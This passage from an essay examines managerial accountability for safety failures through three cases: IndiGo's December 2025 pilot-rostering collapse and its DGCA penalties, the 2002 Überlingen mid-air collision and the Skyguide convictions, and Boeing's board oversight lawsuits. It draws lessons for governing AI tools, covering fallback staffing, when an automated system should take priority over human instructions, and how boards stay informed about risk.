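Now the regulator raises weekly rest by 12 hours, to 48. Each captain can work only five days a week, so ten captains cover 50 duties. At three flights per duty, 30 of the week's 180 flights have no captain. The airline needs two more captains, or 20% more, to cover them.

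A limit on night landings can have an even larger effect. Suppose 30 of the duties end with a landing at night, and the regulator cuts the number each captain may make from six a week to two:

| Rules and captains | Duties they can cover (60 needed) | Night landings they can make (30 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, 10 captains | 60 | 60 |
| New rules, 10 captains | 50 | 20 |
| New rules, 12 captains | 60 | 24 |
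| New rules, 15 captains | 75 | 30 |

An airline that hired 12 captains to meet the rest rule would still be unable to fly six of its night landings. Recruiting and training captains takes months, so an airline that discovers the shortage when the rules take effect can only move flights to the daytime or cancel them. If it ran the future schedule through its planning software with the new limits, planners could see much earlier which flights lacked a crew.

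### Three days in December

IndiGo had plenty of time for such a test. The DGCA issued its new Flight Duty Time Limitations in January 2024. A Delhi High Court order then required the DGCA to bring in 15 clauses on 1 July 2025 and the other seven on 1 November, according to Hindustan Times' *No easing of pilot duty rules from March* (2026). The second group mostly concerned night flying. The changes included the two in the example. DW reported that weekly rest rose from 36 hours to 48 and that the limit on night landings fell from six a week to two.

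The civil aviation minister told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government of full compliance and confirmed that it could fly its winter schedule (Naidu (2025), in *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*). On 5 December the airline operated 706 flights, compared with a peak of 2,348 a day that year.

IndiGo initially blamed minor technology glitches, the winter schedule, bad weather, congestion and the new rules. That explanation was incomplete, because Air India and SpiceJet faced the same rules and did not have to cancel flights. It is unclear why the collapse came a month after the November deadline. A roster with almost no margin may have lasted until the first bad week.

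To get flights moving, the DGCA exempted IndiGo from some of the night-flying limits until 10 February 2026. It also placed inspectors in the airline's operations control centre. Telegraph India's *IndiGo assures DGCA of full compliance with revised pilot duty norms* (2026) reported that the DGCA cut IndiGo's winter schedule by 10%. Pilots' unions criticised the exemption because the rules were meant to prevent fatigue.

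### What the inquiry found

A four-member DGCA committee concluded that IndiGo had over-optimised its operations and prepared inadequately for the rules. Managers had focused so heavily on getting the most out of crews, aircraft and the route network that the rosters had very little buffer. Joy reports in *DGCA slaps Rs 22.20 crore fine on IndiGo over December flight disruptions* that the rosters maximised duty periods and relied increasingly on dead-heading, in which crew travel as passengers to reach their next flight, and on tail swaps, in which the airline changes the aircraft assigned to a flight. These practices can save money on a normal day, but they make flights depend on one another, so a crew that travels on a late flight will be late for the one it is due to operate.

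The committee also found "deficiencies in system software support". Public accounts of the inquiry do not identify the software or its faults. The planning software may have applied the new limits wrongly or too late, which proper testing would have revealed. Alternatively, the rosters may have been legal, but controllers may have lacked the tools to rebuild them quickly once crews were in the wrong cities, which would mean the fallback failed. IndiGo's annual report mentions AI, but in customer service, where an assistant supported 1.8 million enquiries.

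Whatever the software defect was, the DGCA also found management at fault for failing to identify planning deficiencies and to keep enough buffer. This is consistent with how optimisation works, because the software optimises for whatever objective the airline sets.

### The penalties

The DGCA issued eight orders on 17 January 2026. The table combines Joy's account with a filing by InterGlobe Aviation, which operates IndiGo, titled *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026).

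| Who | Penalty | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, Pieter Elbers | Caution | Inadequate overall oversight of flight operations and crisis management |
| Chief operating officer, Isidre Porqueras, the accountable executive | Warning | Failure to assess the effect of the winter schedule and the new duty rules |
| Senior vice-president, operations control centre | Warning. The company had to relieve him of his operational duties and give him no accountable position | Failures in planning and in applying the new rules on time |
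| Director of flight operations, deputy head of flight operations, and assistant vice-president for crew planning | Warnings | Lapses in operations, supervision, staffing and roster management |
| The company | Fine of ₹22.20 crore (222 million rupees, or about $2.5 million) and a ₹50 crore bank guarantee | Breaches of the duty rules and of operating requirements |

For one of the fine's two parts, IndiGo paid ₹30 lakh (3 million rupees) for each of six breaches. These included inadequate roster buffers, a failure to balance commercial aims against the crews' ability to work effectively, and the failure of "accountable management" to ensure that the airline financed and conducted its operations to the DGCA's standards, according to Business Standard's *DGCA fines IndiGo ₹22.2 crore for massive flight disruptions in December* (2026).

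The rest of the penalty was ₹30 lakh a day for 68 days of non-compliance, from 5 December to 10 February. The DGCA had exempted IndiGo from some of the rules during that period, so the airline was in effect paying for its exemption. When the DGCA issued the orders, 24 of the 68 days were still in the future.

IndiGo gets the guarantee back as the DGCA verifies reforms in four areas: leadership and governance (₹10 crore, within three months); staffing, rostering and fatigue management (₹15 crore, over six months); digital systems (₹15 crore, within nine months); and sustained oversight by the board (₹10 crore, between nine and 15 months).

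### How IndiGo responded

IndiGo said it would take appropriate measures and was already reviewing the resilience of its internal processes. In its annual report, InterGlobe Aviation (2026) apologised for the disruption and said it had complied with the orders. The report's account of the orders mentions neither an appeal nor the return of any part of the guarantee, and as of early December 2026 neither the company nor the DGCA appears to have announced either. The nine-month deadline for digital systems passed in October, so a public statement on whether the DGCA has accepted the upgrades would now be useful.

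The company was less contrite before India's competition authority, which ordered an investigation in February 2026 into whether the cancellations had unlawfully restricted passengers' choices. IndiGo denied any anti-competitive effect and offered commitments on crisis management and passenger care. In the summary attached to the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application Submitted by InterGlobe Aviation* (2026), the airline described a one-off event caused by "unfortunate and partially unforeseen circumstances" and said the DGCA had reached the same conclusion. That is hard to reconcile with the published findings, because the airline had nearly two years' notice of the rules and the DGCA faulted its management for not planning for them.

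Elbers left on 10 March 2026, citing personal reasons, according to Entrepreneur India's *IndiGo Q4 Results* (2026). Rahul Bhatia, the managing director, took over until Willie Walsh became chief executive in August.

### The Air India order

Six months before the IndiGo disruption, the DGCA had dealt more severely with scheduling managers at Air India. On 20 June 2025 it ordered the airline to remove three officials, including a divisional vice-president, from all crew scheduling work and to begin disciplinary proceedings against them. Air India had scheduled crews who did not meet requirements on licensing, rest or recent flying experience. The airline found the violations in a review after changing its crew management software, and reported them itself. It carried out the order and had its chief operations officer oversee the control centre directly in the meantime.

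That last step put a more senior person closer to the problem, which may have helped. The DGCA described the violations as repeated and serious, so a just culture would not necessarily have protected the officials. But removing them after a voluntary disclosure might lead a scheduler elsewhere who discovers an illegal roster to conclude that it is safer to correct it quietly than to report it.

### Better oversight or blame for subordinates?

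The DGCA sent its first notices to IndiGo's chief executive and accountable executive, and later faulted the accountable executive for not assessing the effect of a known change. That assessment is a basic part of a safety management system, and an executive cannot dismiss it as a detail for the rostering department.

The accountable executive received a warning, while the more junior head of the control centre was warned and lost his post. A control centre manages each day's flights with the pilots and schedule it is given. If its head helped plan for the new rules, as the DGCA's stated ground suggests, removing him may have been fair. But the published findings don't show who set the number of pilots, who approved the winter schedule, or whether the control centre head asked for more standbys and did not get them. If he lacked authority over those decisions, he took the blame for a shortage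 that others had created. It is also unclear whether the chief operating officer could hire pilots without the chief executive's approval, although an accountable executive is supposed to control the necessary money.

Replacing a manager does not change the objective in the rostering software or the number of pilots. The guarantee is better designed to change them, because IndiGo recovers the money only if the DGCA verifies changes to staffing, software and board oversight. But the guarantee is small, equal to about five hours of the airline's average revenue for the year, and the fine equals a little over two. Outlook Business (2026) reported that experts doubted the penalty would deter future failures. IndiGo's commercial losses were far larger. By the minister's account, it had refunded over ₹750 crore within days, and its share of the domestic market fell by four percentage points in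 a month.

IndiGo has since hired more pilots. It had 5,700 at the end of March 2026 and reportedly 6,300 by September, according to Mint's *Indigo hired 600 pilots in FY26, 400 more to join* (2026). It is unclear how much of this hiring resulted from the warnings, since the airline also had to prepare for the full duty rules and win back passengers.

Other cases suggest that the DGCA's penalties do not consistently follow seniority or the scale of the harm. In September 2025 it fined two IndiGo directors ₹20 lakh each because the airline had allegedly failed to use qualified simulators for some pilot training. Rediff's *IndiGo Loses Appeal Over Pilot Training Penalty* reported that an appeal failed in January 2026. None of the six managers in the December case had to pay anything personally. In orders IndiGo received on 30 November 2026 over alleged maintenance lapses, the DGCA fined employees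 a total of ₹3.75 lakh and suspended or withdrew some of their authorisations, but penalised no directors or senior managers, according to ETV Bharat's *DGCA Passes Orders Against IndiGo For Lapses Flagged During Audit In July* (2026). The employees may well have been at fault, but when several people make similar mistakes, an accountable executive should find out whether the mistakes shared a cause, such as too little time for each job.

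### The regulator's own part

The DGCA had accepted IndiGo's assurance that it could fly the winter schedule under the new rules. When the minister defended the government's response in parliament, an opposition member asked whether the government itself bore no responsibility. The ministry later ordered an internal inquiry at the DGCA, and The Wire's report (2026) linked to an article in which a parliamentary panel called both the regulator's and the airline's replies "evasive". Critics called for a complete overhaul of the regulator, according to Infrastructure Today's *DGCA Fines IndiGo ₹222 Million, Warns Management Over December Flight Disruptions*.

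Comparing the number of pilots available with the number required at each rank might have exposed the problem in October. In January, IndiGo gave the DGCA these figures for the Airbus pilots it would need once the exemption ended. *IndiGo assures DGCA of operational stability, no cancellations from Feb* (Singh, 2026) reports that the airline had 2,400 captains against a requirement of 2,280, and 2,240 first officers against 2,050. Every flight needs both, so the captains' 5% margin was the limiting one. The figures don't show whether the requirement already includes standby pilots, and 5% is thin if it doesn't.

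IndiGo's disruption also weakened the fatigue protection the rules were meant to provide. The DGCA then deferred the second phase for every airline, including those that had not cancelled flights. Pilots' groups have brought a contempt case over the changes, while Bhatia has asked for a review of the rules, arguing that they raise costs and reduce productivity. The DGCA has told airlines that it will allow no variations from March 2027. Before then, it could require each airline to test its planned schedule against the full rules and submit a list, signed by the accountable executive, of the flights left without a crew.

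## The Überlingen collision: failed warnings and convicted managers

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. All 71 people on board died, most of them Russian schoolchildren. The controller responsible worked in Zurich for Skyguide, the largely state-owned company that manages air traffic over Switzerland and this part of Germany.

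AI played no part in the accident, as the warning systems followed rules that engineers had written. Maintenance work had disabled one of these systems, and another gave a command that contradicted the controller's. Five years after the collision, a Swiss court convicted three Skyguide managers and a project leader of negligent homicide, a far more serious outcome than the warnings IndiGo's managers received from the regulator.

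### The night at Zurich control

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes work to redraw the sectors of Zurich's upper airspace, planned to start at 11 p.m. and last about six hours. During the work, the controllers' radar ran in fallback mode. The screens still showed aircraft, but the software no longer matched new radar targets with their flight plans, and the minimum distance between aircraft at the same height rose from 5 to 7 nautical miles. The visual conflict alert, an on-screen warning that two aircraft are about to come too close, did not work in this mode, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was off.

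At about 11:15 p.m., one of the two controllers on the night shift went to rest in a lounge out of calling distance, where he would normally have stayed until early morning. The other, Peter Nielsen, took over all the control work and some duties of the supervisor, who had finished at 11. Neither controller knew that a delayed Airbus would soon need guidance into the regional airport at Friedrichshafen. When it appeared, Nielsen had to handle it from a second workstation with its own radio frequency and a radar picture at a different scale, rolling his chair between the two workstations.

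At 11:23 p.m. the direct telephone lines to other control centres went out of service for the same work. The backup system had a fault, and Nielsen tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen. Karlsruhe's own conflict alert went off 128 seconds before the collision, and controllers there tried eleven times to call Zurich. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody told Nielsen, and he did not answer the four calls that then came in.

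The BFU considered the radar's fallback mode good enough for safe operations, and thought one controller could generally have handled three aircraft. The missing visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, almost two minutes before Nielsen acted. But controllers are supposed to keep aircraft apart without that alert, and a colleague at the next desk might have seen the conflict anyway. An organisation that assessed the fallback mode, the single controller and the missing alert separately could have approved all three.

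### Who knew and who agreed

| Condition | Who knew | Who agreed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Radar in fallback mode | The planners, the technicians and Nielsen. Skyguide's safety department did not know about the work | Management planned it, and Nielsen let technicians switch his workstation over |
| No visual conflict alert | Nielsen did not know. The planning memo did not mention the alert, and the system manager's briefing did not explain what the radar would lose | Nobody assessed the loss |
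| Telephone lines off | Nielsen, the technicians and the system manager. Neighbouring centres did not know, because the manual required a warning but gave nobody the job of sending it | Nielsen refused at first, then agreed when the system manager promised the lines back in about 15 minutes |
| One controller working | Managers and quality assurance staff had known of the practice for years | Controllers arranged it among themselves and managers tolerated it |

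Nielsen had agreed to several of these conditions, so he formally had authority over them. But he had no training as a supervisor and did not know which functions were unavailable in fallback mode. Skyguide had also put a technical expert and an extra system manager in the building to help with the work. Nobody explained their roles to him, and he thought the expert was another technician.

Neither controller had read the written instructions for the night, although their schedule allowed ten minutes a day for such reading. The BFU gave this little weight because the documents did not explain how the work would affect the equipment.

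Skyguide had written rules for when one controller could safely work alone, but they covered only daytime. The rules appear in the report's appendices, which begin with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. They required working radar and communications, an operational visual alert, and a supervisor who checked the traffic frequently. The night shift once had three controllers, so that two could work while the third rested. When staff shortages reduced the shift to two, the long breaks continued.

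Nielsen had also been working alone in May 2001, when two aircraft came closer than the rules allowed. Skyguide discussed the incident with him for 30 minutes, kept no record of the conversation, and added a distance scale to the controllers' screens instead of addressing the staffing. On the night of the collision, the scale was unavailable because of maintenance, and Nielsen was again working alone.

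After two near misses, Swiss investigators and the aviation regulator had questioned single-controller operations in the daytime. Skyguide replied that the practice was common internationally, but did not objectively assess the risk. Its safety policy of October 2001 promised regular assessments of changes to systems and procedures. The department responsible for these assessments could not assess this change because nobody had told it about the work.

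### Fifty seconds

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates every second how long it will be until they are closest. At cruising altitude, it issues a traffic advisory when that time falls to 48 seconds and a resolution advisory, a command to climb or descend, at 35 seconds. The computers in the two aircraft coordinate their first commands so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend, but the pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves.

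The BFU matched the cockpit recordings with the radar and radio data:

| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory, with the copilot away from his seat | |
| 43 | | | Nielsen begins an instruction to the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the pilot begins to descend | TCAS commands a descent, and the captain follows it | |
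| 33 | The copilot points out the climb command. The instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 32 | | | An audible conflict alert sounds, but nobody hears it |
| 29 | The crew then acknowledges the descent | | Nielsen repeats the instruction |
| About 20 | The instructor looks for the other aircraft on the wrong side | | Nielsen reports traffic to the right, although the Boeing is on the left |
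| 22 to 13 | The descent continues | TCAS commands a faster descent, and the crew reports the manoeuvre by radio | Nielsen is dealing with the Airbus and misses the report |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | | The radar picture first shows the Boeing's descent |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The first TCAS commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The BFU also concluded that Nielsen's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The aircraft collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed Nielsen, and both aircraft descended.

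The Tupolev crew had already begun to descend when TCAS commanded a climb, and Nielsen then repeated his instruction to descend. The BFU believes the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. Their training programme included 40 hours of theory and eight hours of practice on the ground, but no simulator practice. The copilot who questioned the descent was sitting behind the pilots and had no official role on the flight.

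### What the rules told the pilots

The available guidance did not make clear whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as among the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, but elsewhere it prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to a TCAS command. The manufacturer called its system a "backup" to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow its commands. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. ICAO's clearest warning against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS command was in an annex devoted mainly to technical specifications.

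The Boeing's operator had told its crews never to manoeuvre against a TCAS command. A leaflet from Europe's joint aviation authorities correctly advised crews to follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for either aircraft. The two crews had therefore trained under different instructions for a system that depends on both responding as intended.

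Three countries published disagreements with the report, and each emphasized failings by others. Bahrain, where the Boeing was registered, wanted stronger criticism of Skyguide's management and more attention to the Tupolev crew's teamwork. Russia stressed Nielsen's mistaken traffic report and argued that the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision. Switzerland wanted the report to list the Tupolev's descent below its assigned altitude as another cause. The aircraft collided 110 feet below that altitude.

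### When the machine should take priority

On 1 October 2002, three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS commands, known as resolution advisories, whatever a controller tells them. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow these advisories even when they conflict with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must not manoeuvre in the direction opposite to an advisory.

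The collision is a difficult case for the principle that a human decision should always prevail. TCAS tracked both aircraft every second, while Nielsen's radar picture changed every 12 seconds. At night and at that height, the pilots could see the other aircraft's lights but could not judge its path. The Boeing crew could hear Nielsen's instructions to the Tupolev on the shared radio frequency, but the Tupolev crew had no such information about the Boeing, which did not report its descent until 13 seconds before the collision. TCAS had coordinated its commands to the two aircraft, and a pilot who stopped to weigh one against a controller's view would have used up some of the 35 seconds available.

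Under the ICAO rule, people still make the important decision, but they make it in advance. Regulators decide which instruction takes priority and what the exceptions are, and airlines train their crews to follow the rule. The pilot carries out the command but may depart from it if, for example, the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft in some other way. An accountable executive can therefore keep human control over a tool without requiring human review of every output, provided somebody has set the tool's limits beforehand.

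The controller also needs to know when a crew is following a TCAS command. Rules in force in 2002 barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its crew had reported a TCAS manoeuvre. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the command, because the captain was initially flying alone and the frequency was then busy. The BFU recommended an automatic link that would send TCAS commands to controllers.

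TCAS was also not designed well enough for crews who did not follow its commands. The version on both aircraft could reverse those commands if a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so TCAS never reversed its commands. Analysts at Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, and that the Boeing crew could have avoided the collision by following it.

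None of this justifies giving a new AI tool the same priority as TCAS. TCAS performs one narrow task according to published logic, and analysts could replay its decisions after the collision. A dispatcher reviewing a proposed route usually has minutes rather than seconds, and may know things about the weather or the aircraft that are missing from the program's data. A tool should take priority only where waiting for a person is more dangerous than following the tool, and where tests have shown its commands are reliable. If a new tool could contradict an existing alarm or a controller, its owner has to decide which one staff should follow, and practise that conflict with them before the tool enters service.

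### The 2007 judgment

On 4 September 2007, the district court in Bülach, near Zurich, ruled on eight Skyguide employees charged with negligent homicide. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* describes them as middle managers, a controller and four technicians. All denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors had asked for suspended prison sentences of six to 15 months.

The court gave three managers 12-month suspended sentences and fined the leader of the maintenance project 13,500 francs. News reports disagree about the project leader's penalty. The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision* gives a fine of 150 francs, while DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) gives 90 days in jail and a fine of 13,500 francs. Swiss courts can set a fine as a number of daily rates, and 90 rates of 150 francs total 13,500 francs, so both reports probably describe parts of the same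 fine. The court acquitted the other four defendants, including the controller who had been resting, as The Independent reported.

Nielsen never faced trial. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision killed him at his home. Several defendants blamed Nielsen for not following procedures, and the managers argued that the controllers had acted unprofessionally.

The judges found that having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision. In their view, the managers tolerated a practice incompatible with safety rules and knew the repairs would make the remaining controller's work harder. According to AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*, the judge said that any one of the managers could have averted the accident by stopping the second controller from taking his break. Judge Rainer Hohler also rejected the excuse that "another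 person could have prevented the disaster".

The court's reasoning matters to any manager who shares responsibility with others. The managers had a duty to staff the centre safely, knew about the practice and had the power to stop it. The court was satisfied that stopping it would have prevented the collision. It did not need to find that they had ordered the practice or intended harm. The lack of written approval did not protect them, because they had let the practice continue for years.

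However, the court convicted no one above middle management. The BFU had found that Skyguide's new safety and risk management systems lacked adequate resources, and that the company had trouble recruiting controllers. More senior managers normally decide budgets and staffing levels, but the chief executive was not among the defendants. Even without the power to hire, a middle manager could have kept both controllers at their desks during the work, which may explain why the court looked at that decision.

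In another Swiss case, a fatal accident was not enough to convict an airline's leaders. Swissinfo's *Managers acquitted in Crossair trial* reports that a federal court acquitted six former managers of the airline Crossair, including its founder and its chief executive, over a crash that killed 24 people. Prosecutors had alleged that management encouraged pilots to ignore safety rules, but the court called this unfounded. At Skyguide, by contrast, the practice was not in doubt, and managers knew about it.

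### Does prosecution discourage reporting?

Skyguide has repeatedly objected to the prosecution of its controllers. The Bülach District Court convicted a controller over a near miss at Zurich Airport in August 2012 in which nobody was hurt. In a statement published by ATC Network as *Air traffic controller found guilty by Bülach District Court*, the company regretted the decision and appealed to just culture. Skyguide later announced that a higher court had acquitted the controller. In a separate case from 2013, Switzerland's highest court upheld a controller's conviction for the first time. 1815.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Verurteilung eines Fluglotsen* quotes the company's view that such trials do not make flying safer.

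The Überlingen investigation supports part of this argument. Nielsen spoke to investigators four times and answered all their questions, and the BFU called his statements an essential basis for its analysis. A controller who expected those answers to lead to a conviction might have said much less. Some Zurich controllers had stopped trusting the company's internal reporting system before the accident because they suspected managers would use reports to punish them.

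But the argument is weaker for managers who tolerate a known danger. Managers usually receive reports rather than file them, and protecting those who fail to act would do little for the people who do the reporting. The managers in this case already knew that controllers worked night shifts alone, so they would have learned nothing new about the practice even if controllers had reported every such shift.

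Prosecution could still do harm by discouraging managers from seeking written warnings, which can become evidence against them. Courts can limit this by asking what a manager should have found out as well as what they knew, and by giving weight to a record of action. For example, a manager at Zurich who had written that one controller was not enough, kept the second on duty and asked for more staff would have had a good defence even if an accident had followed.

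Little evidence suggests that the trial was needed to correct the staffing. In July 2003, four years before the verdict, the BFU recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty at all times. One victim's relative told Russian television he hoped the conviction would warn managers elsewhere. It may have, but nobody has measured whether it did.

### Planning for the loss of a tool

Skyguide's daytime rules sensibly allowed one controller to work alone only while particular equipment was operating, but the company failed to apply this condition at night. Any organisation that reduces staff or relaxes a procedure because of a tool can set a similar condition, so that losing the tool automatically restores the old staffing or procedure. For example, if an airline has lengthened inspection intervals because a program predicts valve failures, an outage should bring back the shorter intervals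 until engineers have verified the program again.

The staffing needed to meet such a rule is easy to estimate. Suppose an airline has 600 flights in an eight-hour shift and a dispatcher needs 24 minutes for each with a route tool, so the airline needs 30 dispatchers. If each flight takes 36 minutes without the tool, the airline needs 45 dispatchers or must reduce the shift to 400 flights. An airline that keeps 30 dispatchers and all 600 flights during an outage has no workable fallback, even if its manual describes one. The 15 extra people must also be able to arrive in time. Zurich's second controller was in the building, but Nielsen did not see the conflict until 43 seconds before the collision.

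Staff need to know when a tool has stopped working. The visual alert was disabled, so Nielsen's screen showed no warning, just as it would have if there had been no conflict. AI tools can fail in the same way, for example when a data feed stops and a hazard detector reports nothing. The BFU recommended that controllers' workstations show when the conflict alert is unavailable. A learned model's display should do the same when its input data are missing.

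Managers should be held to a stricter standard for planned maintenance than for a sudden failure, because they can choose when maintenance happens. Skyguide had issued a memo about the work six days earlier, which left enough time to keep both controllers at their desks and warn Karlsruhe about the telephones. Before such work starts, one named official should list everything that will be unavailable at the same time, including staff on breaks, and accept the combined risk. Nielsen at first refused when the technicians asked to switch off the telephones. The person on duty must be able to stop the work without having to persuade the technicians.

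## Boeing's directors and the duty to monitor safety

The Überlingen trial involved no one above middle management. In the United States, Boeing's stockholders have twice sued the company's directors, first over two crashes of the 737 MAX and later over a door plug that blew out of another MAX in flight. The same Delaware judge let the first suit go ahead in September 2021 and dismissed the second in August 2026. Both rulings depended on the arrangements the directors had made to stay informed about safety. Neither case involved AI, but such arrangements matter to any board whose company relies on tools the directors do not understand.

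### One sensor and two crashes

Judge Zurn's opinion in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) describes how the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in flight. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS was originally designed to act only when both the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and the g-force were high, but in 2016 Boeing changed it so that a high angle alone could trigger it. MCAS took that angle from a single external sensor, a type that birds, lightning or freezing temperatures could disable. If the sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so repeatedly. Boeing found that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond,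 but assumed that pilots would need only four. The pilots' manuals did not explain the system. MCAS contributed to the loss of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018, which killed 189 people, and of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 157.

### The Caremark duty

Boeing is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties to the company. These include a duty of oversight, named after the *Caremark* case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports important risks to the board, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore what it reports. In both cases, stockholders must show bad faith, which means that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and even gross negligence is not enough. The judge in *Caremark* called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

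The Delaware Supreme Court strengthened the first branch in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, a case about contaminated ice cream. The manufacturer's board had no committee, schedule or reporting procedure for food safety. The court held that directors must be especially rigorous about risks "mission critical" to the business. Zurn readily treated aircraft safety as such a risk for Boeing, and a court would surely treat flight safety at an airline the same way.

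A claim of this kind belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company should sue. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf only if they allege specific facts showing that the board cannot make that decision fairly, for example because most of the directors would probably be liable themselves. Both Boeing rulings dealt with this preliminary question. Zurn read the board's documents but heard no witnesses, and she otherwise assumed that the stockholders' specific allegations were true.

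### What the board did not hear before the crashes

The stockholders' main allegations in the first case were about missing arrangements:

- No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mostly financial risk, and never mentioned safety in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding in 2019.
- Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. When the directors approved the MAX in 2011, nobody asked how larger engines might affect safety, according to three people who were there.
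- Management had no procedure for reporting safety problems to the board. Boeing's internal safety review group handled concerns at middle-management level and had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018, a manager at the 737 factory warned that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Neither this nor any other employee's complaint about the MAX reached the board.

Directors therefore depended on what Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive and chairman, chose to tell them. He first wrote to them about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, in a half-page email in which he called the fleet safe and did not mention MCAS. The board held its first call about the crash 25 days after it happened, and attendance was optional. The agenda for a two-day board meeting in December allowed five minutes for a legal memo that included the crash. In February 2019 the board decided to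 delay any investigation of its own, and a second 737 MAX crashed 13 days later.

The directors argued that they had overseen safety by following the FAA's certification of the aircraft. Zurn rejected this because a company can comply with regulations without its board monitoring safety. The same reasoning would apply if an airline's board relied on a supplier's statement that an AI tool had every required approval or needed none.

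The directors' emails also counted against them. Five days after the second crash, Arthur Collins proposed a full board meeting on quality and recalled that another board he had served on began every meeting with product quality and safety. Zurn concluded from such messages that the directors knew what they should have had in place. This is a little harsh on Collins, who was trying to improve matters, but he made the suggestion only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

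Zurn found that the stockholders had alleged enough under both branches. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) explains that the second branch rested on warnings that the board ignored between the two crashes. Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers because the stockholders had not shown that the board was unable to sue the officers. She did not decide whether the officers had done their jobs.

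### A settlement without a finding of liability

The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The directors denied all wrongdoing. Boeing had estimated in 2020 that the crashes had cost it more than $22 billion. The settlement was about 1% of that, but it was the largest recovery in a Caremark case in Delaware. Two stockholders objected, partly because they wanted the directors to contribute personally or express regret. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), Zurn replied that the directors "have not been held liable", since the claims had only survived a motion to dismiss.

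The directors might have won at trial. The stockholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, told the court it would have been very difficult to prove that bad-faith oversight failures had led to the first crash. He thought the stronger claim was that the directors should have acted between the crashes, but the damages for that period would have been much smaller.

Boeing also agreed to changes that a court could not have ordered after a trial. The board had already created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, and the settlement required all its members to be independent directors. The chief aerospace safety officer had to report to the full board at least twice a year, and at least three directors had to have relevant expertise. Boeing also had to separate the roles of chief executive and chair, and appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

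### The door plug and the second lawsuit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. The supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To repair them, Boeing's workers removed four bolts and opened the plug, then closed it without putting the bolts back. They made no record of removing the bolts, and nobody inspected the closed plug.

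Boeing's stockholders sued again, arguing that a company that fails again after promising reforms should face stiffer liability (Bloomberg Government, *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit*, 2026). But the reforms helped the directors by producing the reports that the board had lacked in the first case. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit on 13 August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

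| | 737 MAX crashes (2021 ruling) | Door plug (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Board committee | None for aircraft safety | Aerospace Safety Committee, with at least 23 meetings from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Board agenda | Safety not a regular item | Safety discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from management | Occasional messages, mostly when the chief executive chose | Regular reports on risks, incidents, repairs and compliance |
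| Bad news | Management passed on mainly favourable news | Directors heard about supplier defects, inexperienced staff and poor record-keeping |
| Employees' concerns | No route to the board | Regular updates on the company's reporting programme |
| First response | Optional call after 25 days | Safety committee met within a day and visited the factory within two weeks |
| Alleged red flags | The first crash and reports about MCAS were enough for the claim to proceed | Dozens of board reports, none of them enough |
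| Result | Settlement of $237.5 million | Dismissal, now under appeal |

### Why the warnings were not red flags

The second complaint had 95 pages of allegations about board reports, and the stockholders called nearly all of those reports red flags. Zurn was concerned that accepting this argument would turn thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. If every report could be used against them, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer. To support liability, a warning had to show that the company was breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and it had to be closely related to what then happened.

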